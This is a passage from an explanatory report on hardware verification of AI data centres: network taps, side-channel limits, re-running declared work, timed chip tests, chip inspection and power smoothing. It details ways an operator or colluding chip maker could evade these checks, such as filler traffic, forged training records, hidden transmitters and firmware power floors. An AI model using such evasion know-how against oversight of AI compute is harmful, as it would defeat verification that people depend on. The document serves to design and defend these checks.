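Cankaya puts the price of a 256-chip unit at about $12 million, including its share of the building. At that price, our data centre would cost about $470 million. Taps inside it would cost roughly 0.2–1.5% of that, or between $1 million and $7 million. These figures cover only materials, not the guards and inspections needed to stop the operator from running a cable around the taps.

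The upper end of the range reflects the difficulty of taking light from a fast link. A splitter would divert 5–10% of the light, which may leave too little for the receiver. Cankaya expects the fibre normally used for longer links to tolerate this loss. Many shorter links use a cheaper type of fibre that mostly can't tolerate it, so the operator would have to replace the optical parts. Even where splitters work, they could cause more failures. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already receive weak signals, and a brief interruption can disturb a training run across thousands of chips.

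### Why links within a rack are hardest to reach

Chips in the same rack usually communicate over copper wire, and a piece of glass can't split an electrical signal. A tap would have to receive the signal, decode it and send it on again. On the fastest links, the signal may arrive with only about 1/30,000 of its original power.

Rack traffic could be recorded in two ways. The company that makes the rack's switches could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic. Nvidia makes the switches in its own racks, so there the verifier would need the chip maker's help. Or a supplier of signal repeaters could add such an output to its product, and the operator could insert the repeaters into the cables. Current repeaters add about 60 billionths of a second of delay at each link, which matters when chips exchange data constantly. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing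 could start.

Racks are also getting bigger. Nvidia's current design joins 72 chips with copper, and Cankaya thinks one rack of a planned larger version could train a model that would count as advanced in 2026. Google links more than 9,000 of its TPUs in one "pod", with optical connections that are unusually hard to split. If the ten thousand chips in our example were TPUs, nearly all of them could be in one pod, and taps between pods would miss almost all of the traffic. In general, a tap closer to the chip records more direct evidence of the work, but the verifier needs more help from the chip maker to install it.

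The maker's design can also defeat a tap by encrypting the traffic. Nvidia is extending confidential computing to the links between its chips. If the keys never leave the protected hardware, neither the operator nor Nvidia can recover them later, and the recorded traffic is unreadable. Confidential computing would therefore make taps less useful, even though it makes on-chip reports more secure. The verifier could require the operator to switch it off on tapped links, though this would somewhat reduce security. According to Cankaya, most other makers' AI chips do not encrypt these links.

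### Enclosing the chips with a guard

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a related proposal to put AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that would monitor the data going in and out, much as a tap does. Early versions of the proposal emphasised that the processor could also block a server from running forbidden work. Like the self-limiting chips that Baker and colleagues describe, such a server would be of little use in an undeclared data centre, because the enclosure would stay with it.

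It also carries the same risk that a rival could misuse the power to shut it down. The gateway's splitters let each side see what the other's device transmits. But a guard that makes decisions inside a sealed box requires much more trust, so both sides would have to vet its design.

Some versions could work with existing hardware. An enclosure can go around a whole server, with a monitoring device that taps the network cards and cables connecting the server to others. These parts are modular, and their specifications are relatively open. The strongest versions would monitor everything that enters or leaves each chip, including its traffic with its memory and neighbouring chips. They would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and therefore the chip maker's help. If the maker built the guard, or the circuit that copies data to it, the verifier would also depend on the maker for accurate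 evidence.

### Paths that no tap covers

The main objection to network taps is that data may leave by a path no tap covers. Electronic equipment can leak data through radio waves, vibrations and disturbances in its power supply, and a determined state could hide extra transmitters in its servers. If enough data can leave in these ways, even a complete record of cable traffic is weak evidence of what left the servers.

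In April 2026, Cankaya considered the risk negligible if the inspectors took some basic precautions, because the fastest such channel in a survey of the literature carried only about 1,000 bits a second over a few metres. A month later, a second survey, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), reported that researchers had sent 300,000 bits a second over very short distances using ordinary computer parts, and millions with purpose-built equipment.

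MIRI's study proposes limiting the leak to a few thousand bits a second, because stopping it completely would be far more expensive. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak out. That rate is also much too low to link several sites for an ordinary training run. An operator that wants to appear compliant must avoid detection every time, so several imperfect defences together may be enough to deter it.

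The limit comes from a standard formula in information theory for the most data that a channel can carry:

*C* = *B* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. Inspectors can reduce *S* with metal enclosures and filters, and increase *N* by broadcasting noise. They can also listen for signals and search for hidden equipment, which forces the operator to keep its signal faint. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. This ratio is plausible because some enclosures built to a US intelligence specification already weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold. An enclosure around AI racks would weaken them less, since it needs openings for air, power and cooling water, so the scheme doesn't rely on enclosures alone.

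MIRI's study estimates that the materials cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the cost of the racks. With 72 chips to a rack, our data centre would have about 140 racks and need between $0.6 million and $2.6 million of materials. Inspections could cost much more, since taking apart and destroying ten racks would cost $40 million at the study's price of $4 million a rack. Ten racks chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one with hidden transmitters if a fifth of all the racks contained them, and about a 40% chance if one in twenty did.

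Those chances hold only if the inspectors recognise a hidden transmitter when they find one. The study's author is unsure whether a thorough search would favour the inspectors or the cheat if the equipment were buried deep in the hardware. A chip maker colluding with the operator would be especially well placed to bury it there, so paths the taps don't cover are a greater risk for a verifier that distrusts the maker than for one that distrusts only the operator. The plan is based on three weeks of desk research, without a prototype. The author expects states to build one and try to defeat it before relying on it.

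Even if the defences worked as planned, 5,000 bits a second could carry about 150 to 300 tokens a second, or roughly a page of text every few seconds. An operator could still consult a secret model at that rate. To find out whether the operator had trained the model in the building, the verifier would need taps between the chips or some other way to detect training.

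## Checking the records by re-running work and by timed tests

A hash from a network tap stops the operator from changing its records later, but it doesn't show which computation produced the traffic. Suppose the operator trains a model overnight, sends filler text across the boundary to keep traffic at its usual level, and then declares that the text was answers from its permitted model. When the inspectors ask for the text, what they receive matches the hashes. To expose the lie, someone has to run the permitted model on the declared requests and check whether it produces the same text.

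Baker and colleagues list two properties that a declaration needs. It is *faithful* if running the declared work produces the recorded results. It is *unique* if, in practice, nobody could have made a faithful declaration without doing that work. Re-running the work tests only whether the declaration is faithful. An operator that finds a faster way to get the same results can pass the test and use the time it saves for other work.

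### A challenge in the trusted cluster

Because a re-run needs the model's weights and the customers' data, it takes place in a trusted cluster, a small, guarded set of computers with only a few controlled links to the outside. The fullest account of one comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft of an untested design. He would put the cluster inside the operator's own data centre, so that no confidential data leave the site even in encrypted form. A challenge has six steps:

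1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the cluster over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The operator supplies the original data behind those hashes, a list of the work they belong to, and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. Computers chosen by each side reassemble the data and check them against the hashes and the list.
4. The computers run the declared model on the declared requests and compare the results with the recorded answers.
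5. They check that the work obeys the rules, for example that it is inference and uses a permitted model.
6. They compare verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves over a link that both sides can watch.

If nothing is wrong, the result may be only a list of the hashes checked. If there is a violation, the result can list the hashes of the suspicious data.

The operator fails outright if it can't supply data that match a hash. A re-run that gives a different answer is less conclusive because faulty equipment could be the cause, so the inspectors have to investigate. If the computers disagree, they release nothing and both sides look for the cause. A verifier could abuse this last rule by making its own computer fail on purpose, using each failure to signal one bit of secret information. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how many failures to tolerate.

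The cluster needs much stricter protection against leaks than the data centre around it. MIRI's plan tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits a second from the data centre. But in the cluster, computers that the verifier controls handle the operator's secrets, and Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. He expects the cluster could be as small as three racks, which would make extreme precautions affordable.

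### Fast processors under the control of simple ones

Only complex, fast chips can re-run a large model in a reasonable time, and neither side can be sure that such a chip is free of backdoors. Cankaya's design lets the verifier use these chips by pairing each one with a small, simple processor that the verifier trusts. The simple processor sends the fast chip the model and the request but not the operator's recorded answer, then compares the fast chip's result with that answer. A compromised fast chip can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so it can pass only by doing the calculation.

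The simple processor has so little to do that engineers may be able to prove its design correct. TrustGuard, a research prototype, is a partial precedent. It uses a small device, designed in only 3,543 lines of code, to check the output of an untrusted processor.

Withholding the answer doesn't help if the operator's chip and the fast processor share a hidden flaw. If a maker designed all its chips to alter certain results in the same way, a re-run on that maker's chips would produce the same altered results and pass the check. Cankaya therefore wants at least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. A maker would then have to corrupt other companies' products too. There is little practical experience with such diversity. SAFER PATH, an earlier design that also relied on it, got only as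 far as a prototype with 30 identical cores on one chip.

### How many records to check

The inspectors don't have to re-run everything. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false. A record chosen at random is then genuine with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier chooses *k* records independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of picking at least one false record is

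*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 0.1% of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the operator. The table, from Cankaya's figures, shows how quickly the chance of catching the operator rises.

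| Records checked | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks for the same assurance about the fraction of records that are false. Far fewer checks may be enough to catch a large training run. If the chips in our example are A100s, a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations spread over a year would take about a tenth of their total capacity, even at top speed. If the operator covered that time with false records, and each record represented the same amount of chip time, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of finding one.

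Real records cover different amounts of chip time, and an operator could hide a lot of work behind a few very long jobs. The verifier should therefore choose records with probability proportional to the chip time they account for. It has to choose after the operator has committed to its records, and in a way the operator cannot predict. The formula does not cover work that left no record.

The most important assumption is that re-running the work always exposes a false record. If it does so only with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *qp*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* at 10%, the chance of detection in the 3,200-challenge example falls from 96% to 27%. If the operator has a forgery that always passes, no number of checks will detect it.

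Technical faults can also make honest records fail a check. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks should find about three of them. But if one honest record in a thousand fails because of a fault, an innocent operator would also produce about three failures. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether it was caused by cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. He wants the two sides to measure the usual fault rate before relying on the system, and to agree on how much more the operator must disclose after each failure.

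### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A chip that kept only three significant digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition can depend on the chip model, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together.

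Most of these rounding differences are tiny, but one can occasionally make the model choose a different word. Each word influences the next, so the rest of the answer may change completely. The operator can make the random choice of words repeatable by recording the seed, which is the starting number of the random-number generator, but this doesn't remove the rounding differences. A verifier has to accept small deviations, because insisting on identical text might lead it to accuse an honest operator.

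These deviations could leak the roughly 0.1 bits per token mentioned earlier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* bases that estimate on tests Rinberg and colleagues ran on a model that chooses among about 152,000 tokens, so each free choice could carry 17 bits. With a shared seed and a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand, the check reduced that capacity by more than 99.5%.

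If the tolerance is too loose, the operator might also run a version of the model that stores its weights in fewer bits and needs fewer computing resources, then use the spare capacity for hidden work. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called DiFR to catch this. According to Cankaya, the checker reads the whole declared answer at once, as in prefill, which is faster than generating it again word by word. DiFR can detect a change in the number format despite the rounding differences.

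Recent work suggests that a verifier who re-runs inference may not need to allow for much difference between the results. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition and think that relatively simple methods can remove all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that He and the company Thinking Machines Lab found inference to be repeatable bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives the same results whatever the batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed in a large commercial model.

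Cankaya argues that operators can keep their usual software if they avoid calculations whose order depends on which circuit finishes first. They would record the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size, a single number, changes while the service is running. With this information, a different kind of processor can imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small openly available model, but his program is a proof of concept and isn't optimised for speed.

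With such imitation, the verifier could check the work without buying the maker's chips, but would still need to know exactly how those chips round numbers. Verde, another system for comparing results between machines, fixes the order of operations and uses a more precise number format. It produced identical results on several types of GPU, all made by Nvidia.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. But Baker and colleagues note that in some experiments the random differences between honest training runs were small compared with the signs of cheating, so a statistical test may be enough to detect it.

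### Right answers for less work

Even a perfect re-run can't prove that the operator did all the work it declared. Suppose a thousand customers ask the same question. The operator runs the model once, sends everyone the stored answer and declares a thousand runs. Each record passes because the model does give that answer, and the operator has 999 runs' worth of chip time left for training. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the number of near-identical records that an operator may declare.

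An operator could also declare a large model but run a smaller one that can predict its answers. The verifier can counter this by asking for some of the large model's intermediate results, which would be hard to produce without running it. A third trick is to pad the declared program with calculations that don't affect the answer, and then skip them. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to stop, because the verifier has to examine the code for useless steps.

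If the agreement allowed some training, the operator could also forge a training record. It might submit "training" code that loads finished weights hidden in the data, or join segments of different runs and present them as one run. In a joined record, only the few joins are false, so random checks could easily miss them. With one bad join among 100,000 segments, 3,200 random checks would have about a 3% chance of finding it. A quick test of every segment would therefore work better than a thorough test of a sample. The verifier could look for sudden jumps in the weights, or check that the model fits its most recent training data best. Requiring a random order for the data would defeat forgeries that depend on a carefully chosen order. Experiments with these defences have been limited, and Baker and colleagues expect that someone may invent new attacks.

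### Mathematical proofs in place of a cluster

Cankaya's alternative to the trusted cluster is a zero-knowledge proof. The operator's computers produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights. The verifier's devices would never handle the operator's secrets, and the verifier wouldn't need its own fast chips to re-run the work.

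The proofs take a lot of computation to produce. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 3,200 proofs would take about 30 chip-days, which is manageable for a data centre with ten thousand chips, though much larger models would need more. A bigger drawback is that the proofs use whole numbers and only approximate the chip's rounded arithmetic, so they may not reproduce the recorded answer exactly. Standard versions also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Cankaya treats the proofs as a fallback until the technology matures.

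### Timed tests of speed and memory

Re-execution checks a chip's past work. A verifier can also check what a chip is doing now by setting it a task and timing the response, since a chip busy with other work should respond late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports four such tests on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the older T4 and the H100. The researchers ran language models on the same chip during the tests to see how much this slowed the responses.

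| Task | What it measures | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a number whose hash falls below a target | Free capacity for parallel work and memory access | T4 | A small language model caused a moderate delay and a larger one a longer delay |
| Square a large number repeatedly, so that each step needs the previous result | Free capacity in the general-purpose circuits | T4 | Timing was much more regular than in the hash search and sensitive to other work on the same circuits |
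| Multiply pairs of large matrices until a hash of the product falls below a target | Free capacity in the matrix circuits that do most AI arithmetic | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Hash random data that the verifier stored on the chip earlier | Whether the data are still in the chip's own memory | H100 | The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's memory |

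The hash search depends on luck, so one slow answer is weak evidence. The time to find a solution follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging 20 answers reduces the uncertainty to about 22% of the mean, and averaging 100 reduces it to 10%. Repeated squaring takes a fixed number of steps, so the verifier needs fewer samples.

The verifier can check the answers with little computation. In the matrix test, the chip returns a matrix *C* that should be the product of *A* and *B*. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. A wrong product passes one round of this check with probability at most 1/2, so it passes all five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used at most about 3% of the time. Rounding is a problem here too, so the verifier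 has to allow a small difference or use whole-number arithmetic.

The memory test is the most promising of the four because hidden training needs a lot of memory. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, which the chip can't compress, and asked for a new hash of the data at unpredictable times. When they also ran a 72-billion-parameter model, it didn't fit alongside the test data, so part of that data moved to the server's memory and the answers slowed noticeably. An operator could keep the test data in the chip's memory, but the hidden model would then run much more slowly.

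The three speed tests have to run continuously, which uses a lot of power, and the hash search and repeated squaring noticeably slowed a language model on the same chip. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it fills three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, which our operator needs to serve its customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead check for data that should be in memory anyway, such as the weights of the declared model.

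Cankaya describes a more drastic version in which the verifier fills all of a machine's memory and storage with random data and then checks samples of it. This would erase a hidden, partly trained model unless the operator had a copy elsewhere. He estimates the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their drives.

None of these tests is ready for an inspection. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and did not measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss cheating. A late answer shows only that the chip is busy, and the competing work in their experiments was mostly inference, which our operator is allowed to run. The speed tests would therefore be most useful on chips that the operator has declared idle.

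An operator with ten thousand identical chips could also use an idle chip to run a test meant for a busy one. Monfared and colleagues can recognise the chip model from its rounding errors but can't tell two chips of the same model apart. Cankaya calculates that fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds, which a carefully placed timer should be able to detect, but he knows of no demonstration. The verifier could make the substitution harder by testing all the chips at once.

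Timed tests don't require the verifier to trust the chip's counters. If the answer is correct and arrives in time, some processor must have done the calculation. But the test still runs on the operator's chip, through the maker's driver and firmware, and the verifier needs its own clock. Monfared and colleagues took some of their timings with Nvidia's software, so those experiments were not fully independent of the maker. The verifier also has to know the chip's maximum speed and memory size. If a maker had secretly built in extra capacity, the chip could answer on time while doing hidden work.

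## Design information, reference chips and maintenance

Timed tests and several other external methods give the wrong answer if a chip is faster than its maker admits. A current probe or network tap can give a true reading without the chip maker's help, but the verifier also has to know what the chip can do, what the same work looks like on a similar chip, and where to attach its devices. It then has to keep that knowledge up to date while the operator repairs and updates thousands of machines. The chip maker is the obvious source of help with most of this.

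### Published speeds

Nvidia lists the A100's top speed as 19.5 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose circuits, 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues used the last two figures to bound hidden computation. They had to assume a speed for the time not taken up by declared work, and the published maximum is the one a verifier knows in advance.

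An understated speed would help a cheat. A verifier that counts chip-hours works out how long the declared work should have taken:

expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × share of top speed achieved)

If the real top speed were 400 trillion operations a second instead of 312 trillion, the declared work would take only 78% of the expected time, and the operator in our example could use the equivalent of 2,200 of its 10,000 chips for something else. The energy-based bound would also be too low. Based on the A100 measurements, a secret 8-bit speed of 936 trillion operations a second would raise it from 1.16 to about 1.4.

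An overstated speed makes an honest operator look suspicious, because its work seems to take too long. The overstatement does less harm to the energy-based bound, which becomes more conservative than necessary.

Makers compete on speed, so a maker that hid its chips' full speed from every customer would lose sales. But Baker and colleagues point out that a maker might collude with the operator, especially if both are in the same country. The maker could then sell the operator special chips, or unlock extra speed with firmware. The verifier should test chips from the operator's own racks, because chips bought on the open market might be slower.

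The simplest test is to run the same programs on the new chip and on one that the verifier already knows. This gives the new chip's approximate speed and would expose a large exaggeration. It would not reveal a fast mode that is off during the test.

For a more precise answer, Baker and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart. Technicians remove the layers one by one, scan each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits. They can then count how many operations the chip can complete per clock tick, and might measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. For example, a chip that completes 220,000 operations per tick, at 1.4 billion ticks a second, has a top speed of 308 trillion operations a second. If a tenth of the operator's chips were special, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

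But delayering destroys the chip, and it is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with details a few nanometres across. Inspectors could save time by stripping many chips to different depths and scanning them all at once. Scanning five copies of each of 100 layers, to average out errors, would destroy 500 chips, worth $15 million at $30,000 each. This shortcut also assumes that all 500 chips have the same design, which is part of what the inspectors need to check. They could instead scan only some areas of each chip, but a maker could put extra circuits in the areas they skip.

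The maker's design files would make the images much easier for inspectors to interpret. Inspectors could check that the manufactured layout matches the one the maker disclosed, and that the disclosed layout matches the code engineers wrote to describe the chip. One way to do the second check is to rerun the design software, but that can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip and may not produce the same layout each time. Baker and colleagues list this matching problem among the open research challenges. Most of those challenges had received little or no attention by early 2025, partly because security researchers can usually assume that at least one of the designer, the manufacturer and the user is honest.

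If the maker refuses to disclose its designs, inspectors can try to work from the images alone, as chip companies do in disputes over intellectual property. Baker and colleagues think makers might agree to disclosure because it would give customers more confidence in their products. They add that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips, so makers may have less to lose by disclosing it.

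A verifier that uses network taps also needs to know what the chip's instructions mean. The recorded traffic can include kernels, the small programs that tell an AI chip which calculations to do. If the maker's description of an instruction is wrong, the verifier may mistake one calculation for another. Baker and colleagues propose running a random sample of the recorded kernels on secured chips to check that the instructions do what the maker claims. This would catch errors and crude lies but could miss an instruction that behaves differently only in rare circumstances.

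The verifier must then match the kernels to the program that the operator declared. It could translate the declared program into kernels and compare them with the recording, but both sides would have to trust the compiler (the software that does this translation), which the chip maker usually supplies. It could instead reconstruct the program from the recorded kernels, which avoids the compiler but requires even more knowledge of the chip.

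### Chips for comparison

A verifier that re-runs declared work, or trains a classifier to recognise it, often wants the same model of chip as the operator's, but the maker may not be allowed to sell it one. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might therefore be checking chips they cannot legally buy. A treaty could make an exception, or let the inspectors take chips at random from the operator's racks and keep them in the trusted cluster.

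Selecting the reference chips at random from ten thousand would also make it much harder for a dishonest maker to supply misleading ones. If the maker knew which chips were going to the inspectors, it could make them use slightly more power than the operator's. The verifier would then overestimate the energy used by the declared work, and the operator could use the difference for hidden work. Random selection would not, however, expose a backdoor common to all the chips.

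Two chips of the same model may behave differently in different buildings, even if neither has been tampered with. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip's energy efficiency depends on its clock speed, its cooling, the surrounding temperature and how worn it is. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the cluster's speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Reference chips in a cool laboratory may therefore give a poor estimate of how much energy the operator's chips use in a warm hall. The verifier could reduce the error by copying the site's cooling and temperature, but it would still need to know the clock speed.

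For some checks, a verifier can use chips from a different company than the operator's. Cankaya's software can imitate another chip's rounding, so the verifier may be able to reproduce an answer on different hardware. The verifier can't measure the original chip's power use this way. Baker and colleagues suggest predicting the power pattern from a mathematical model of the work and the hardware. AI companies presumably do some of this modelling already to make their clusters efficient, but predicting the pattern well enough to catch cheating is still an open problem. The model would also need chip details that the maker might not publish.

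The verifier can avoid buying chips by recording permitted work on the operator's chips, as Kimpson did. It then needs access to the site and a recording that the operator hasn't contaminated. Kimpson's reference came from six runs on one chip, each about 14 minutes long, for a total of 1.4 hours. If every chip in our data centre needed its own reference, the recordings would take about 14,400 chip-hours. The inspectors could record all the chips at once, but they would need ten thousand probes and a way to prevent hidden training on every chip during the session.

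Using one reference for all chips of the same model would save most of this work. Kimpson used the same card throughout, so his results don't show whether a reference from one card would work on another. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on GPU models it hadn't been trained on, which is encouraging, but it used the chips' own telemetry. An inspectorate could record a few dozen chips, use each recording as the reference for the others and count the false alarms before deciding how many references it needed. It would also have to check that each reference still detected disguised training on the other chips.

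### Attaching a device to a card or a rack

The H200 in Kimpson's experiment was a card that plugs into a slot on a server's circuit board and has a separate power cable. The probe clipped around that cable, so it missed the current that the card drew through the slot, but it still recorded enough to recognise hidden training. To calculate the card's total energy use, a verifier would also have to measure the power drawn through the slot.

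A rack designed as a single machine has fewer places to attach a probe. Harack and colleagues cite Nvidia's rack-sized system with 72 chips, and suggest that customers may organise their work around units of that size. If such a rack carries power to its chips through rigid metal bars and circuit boards, inspectors have no separate cable to clip a probe around, so they would have to open the rack and perhaps modify it.

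Baker and colleagues describe one such change, a small board called an interposer that sits between each chip and its power supply. Each interposer would measure one chip precisely, but our data centre would need ten thousand of them. The chip maker, or another company with detailed drawings, would have to confirm that the board didn't overheat or disturb the voltage, because a badly designed one could damage the chip.

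If the maker refuses to help, the verifier can measure each rack's power use from outside. About 140 power meters, one per rack, would cover our ten thousand chips. Each reading would also include the rack's main processors, network switches and fans, so the verifier would need to estimate their power use and subtract it. A hidden job on one of 72 similar chips would account for at most about 1.4% of the chips' power, which could be hard to notice. Rack meters are therefore better suited to finding large training runs than small ones. They can also show when a rack is active, which is enough for a rough count of chip-hours.

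A wrong wiring diagram could lead inspectors to miss a power feed, and a dishonest maker could leave one off the diagram. The verifier can check for this by comparing meters, since the readings from all the racks in a hall should add up to the reading on the hall's supply, after allowing for losses. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking power readings against heat and cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so a rack with a secret supply would warm its cooling water more than its metered power would. This check needs no design documents, though a small hidden supply might fall within the measurement error.

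The same obstacles apply to a tap inside the rack, where links are proprietary and the chips share a package with their memory. Harack and colleagues propose monitoring the whole group of chips, or pod, as one unit. Inspectors would examine the hardware inside, seal it and record only what passes through a gateway machine. They would also leave a gap of at least a few feet around each pod to reduce the risk of signals leaking to nearby equipment.

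This approach needs less help from the maker, but the verifier can't observe traffic within a pod, so the amount of computation it misses depends on how many chips the maker puts in each pod. Makers have commercial reasons to build larger pods, because chips work together faster over short, direct links. Taps could therefore lose coverage even if no maker wanted to help anyone cheat.

### How power smoothing can hide training

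Changes in a chip's power use pass through power supplies, converters and batteries before reaching an outside meter, and any of these components can weaken the signal. In their study of building meters, Kimpson and colleagues assume by default that the signal passes through unaltered, but they also consider a supply that suppresses one narrow band of frequencies. If that band included the frequency at which a training run's power use varies, the training signal would disappear while the rest of the reading looked normal.

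Engineers deliberately smooth power draw to protect the grid, and this takes little stored energy. The chip described earlier alternates between 650 and 350 watts about once a second. To smooth this to a steady 500 watts, a storage device must absorb 150 watts for half a second and release it over the next half, which requires 75 joules of storage. For the 1,400 chips behind one switchboard in the Meta data centre, the total is 105 kilojoules, or about 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which is less than many laptop batteries hold. The device would have to deliver 210 kilowatts, so it would need to charge and discharge very quickly. A ten-second cycle would require ten times as much storage.

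Inspectors can avoid the smoothing effect of a separate battery by moving the meter, but if the maker puts storage in the rack's own power supplies, inspectors have to open the rack. Smoothing can therefore make them depend on the maker for access, even though they can meter the building's supply without the maker's help.

Firmware smoothing is harder to avoid because it changes the chip's own power use. With the minimum power level that Choukse and colleagues evaluated, a chip with too little real work uses extra power for no computational purpose, so even a probe next to the chip would record smaller power swings.

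A minimum power level could also help an operator hide computation. Suppose firmware kept an idle A100 at 200 watts instead of about 80 watts. The operator could use the wasted 120 watts for secret computation without changing the power reading. At the 2.53 picojoules per operation given earlier for useful work, 120 watts would support about 47 trillion operations a second, or 15% of the chip's top 16-bit speed. The verifier could require the operator to turn the feature off, but the local grid might depend on it.

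A maker could fail to mention a smoothing feature, or describe it wrongly, without meaning to help anyone cheat. Inspectors can test for it by switching a known load on and off at different rates and checking which changes appear on their meter. They should also run actual training, because the firmware might treat it differently from a simple test load. A maker that knew the test could design firmware to recognise it, so the inspectors would have to vary the programs and timing.

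### Repairs

AI chips often develop faults, and operators will want to replace the faulty ones quickly. Harack and colleagues warn that each replacement is an opportunity to bring in altered hardware unless an inspector watches. They expect inspectors to spend a lot of time on site when monitoring begins and to return later for repairs, equipment changes and surprise checks. They say researchers still need to work out how much efficiency operators would lose by waiting for inspectors.

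The loss depends largely on whether the maker designed the rack to keep working around a dead chip. Suppose 5% of the ten thousand chips failed each year, or about 500, and an inspector came once a week, so that each failed chip waited three and a half days on average to be replaced. If only the failed chips were out of use, the data centre would lose roughly 0.05% of its capacity. If every failure put a whole 72-chip rack out of action, it would lose about 3.5%, and an operator could reasonably object to that.

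The verifier could avoid most visits by letting the operator leave broken chips in place. The operator would install spare capacity and run software that tolerates failures. Harack and colleagues suggest this for data centres in sealed shipping containers, which would have to return to an inspection site whenever someone needed to open them. They call the container plan highly speculative, but an ordinary data centre could use the same approach for minor faults.

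Replacement parts may need checks before installation. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where both sides examine hardware together. If one side tested a part alone, the other might suspect it of tampering, such as the verifier adding a listening device. The operator could keep a stock of inspected parts so that repairs wouldn't have to wait for a delivery from the maker. The stock would eventually run out, and a maker that refused further sales could then force the operator to shut down chips or use parts from another source.

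Even if the hardware is sound, a maker might refuse warranty repairs on an altered server or insist that its own technicians do the work. A clip-on current probe is easy to remove and leaves the server unchanged, so it is less likely to cause a dispute than an interposer or a replacement optical part. Before installation, the operator would need the maker's written agreement on which devices it accepts and who pays if one causes damage. If the maker refused, the government that wanted the monitoring could insure the operator.

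A verifier that distrusts the maker would also need to supervise visits by its technicians, who may have to break a seal, connect diagnostic equipment or load special firmware. An inspector can see which parts they replace, but not what a diagnostic program does inside the chip. The safest response would be to test the chip again afterwards and compare its readings with earlier ones.

### Updates and new reference recordings

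The maker can change thousands of chips with a firmware update, without anyone opening a rack. An update can't falsify the reading on an external probe, but it can change the clock speed or power management, and so change what permitted work looks like to the monitor. The monitor might then raise alarms on every chip at once. A dishonest operator could start a hidden training run on the day of an update and blame the alarms on the new firmware.

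To prevent this, the agreement could limit updates to fixed dates and require the operator to try each one on a few chips first. Inspectors would record those chips doing the same work before and after the update. If the readings matched, the inspectors could keep the old references. If not, they would make new ones before the operator updated the remaining chips. There might not be time for this before an urgent security fix, so the agreement would also need an emergency procedure, perhaps with inspectors on site until the new recordings were ready.

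The operator could also postpone all updates. The probes would still work, but the chips would keep any flaws the updates were meant to fix. The same would happen if the maker stopped issuing updates.

Kimpson reports finding no earlier experiment that compared declared work with recordings from off-chip sensors, so his own data are the most direct evidence of how long a reference lasts. Across five runs on four days, the monitor flagged 5 of 850 five-second stretches of decode, all at the very start of a run. Three of the runs were used to set up the monitor, which weakens the result, but the low false-alarm rate on the test day comes from the other two.

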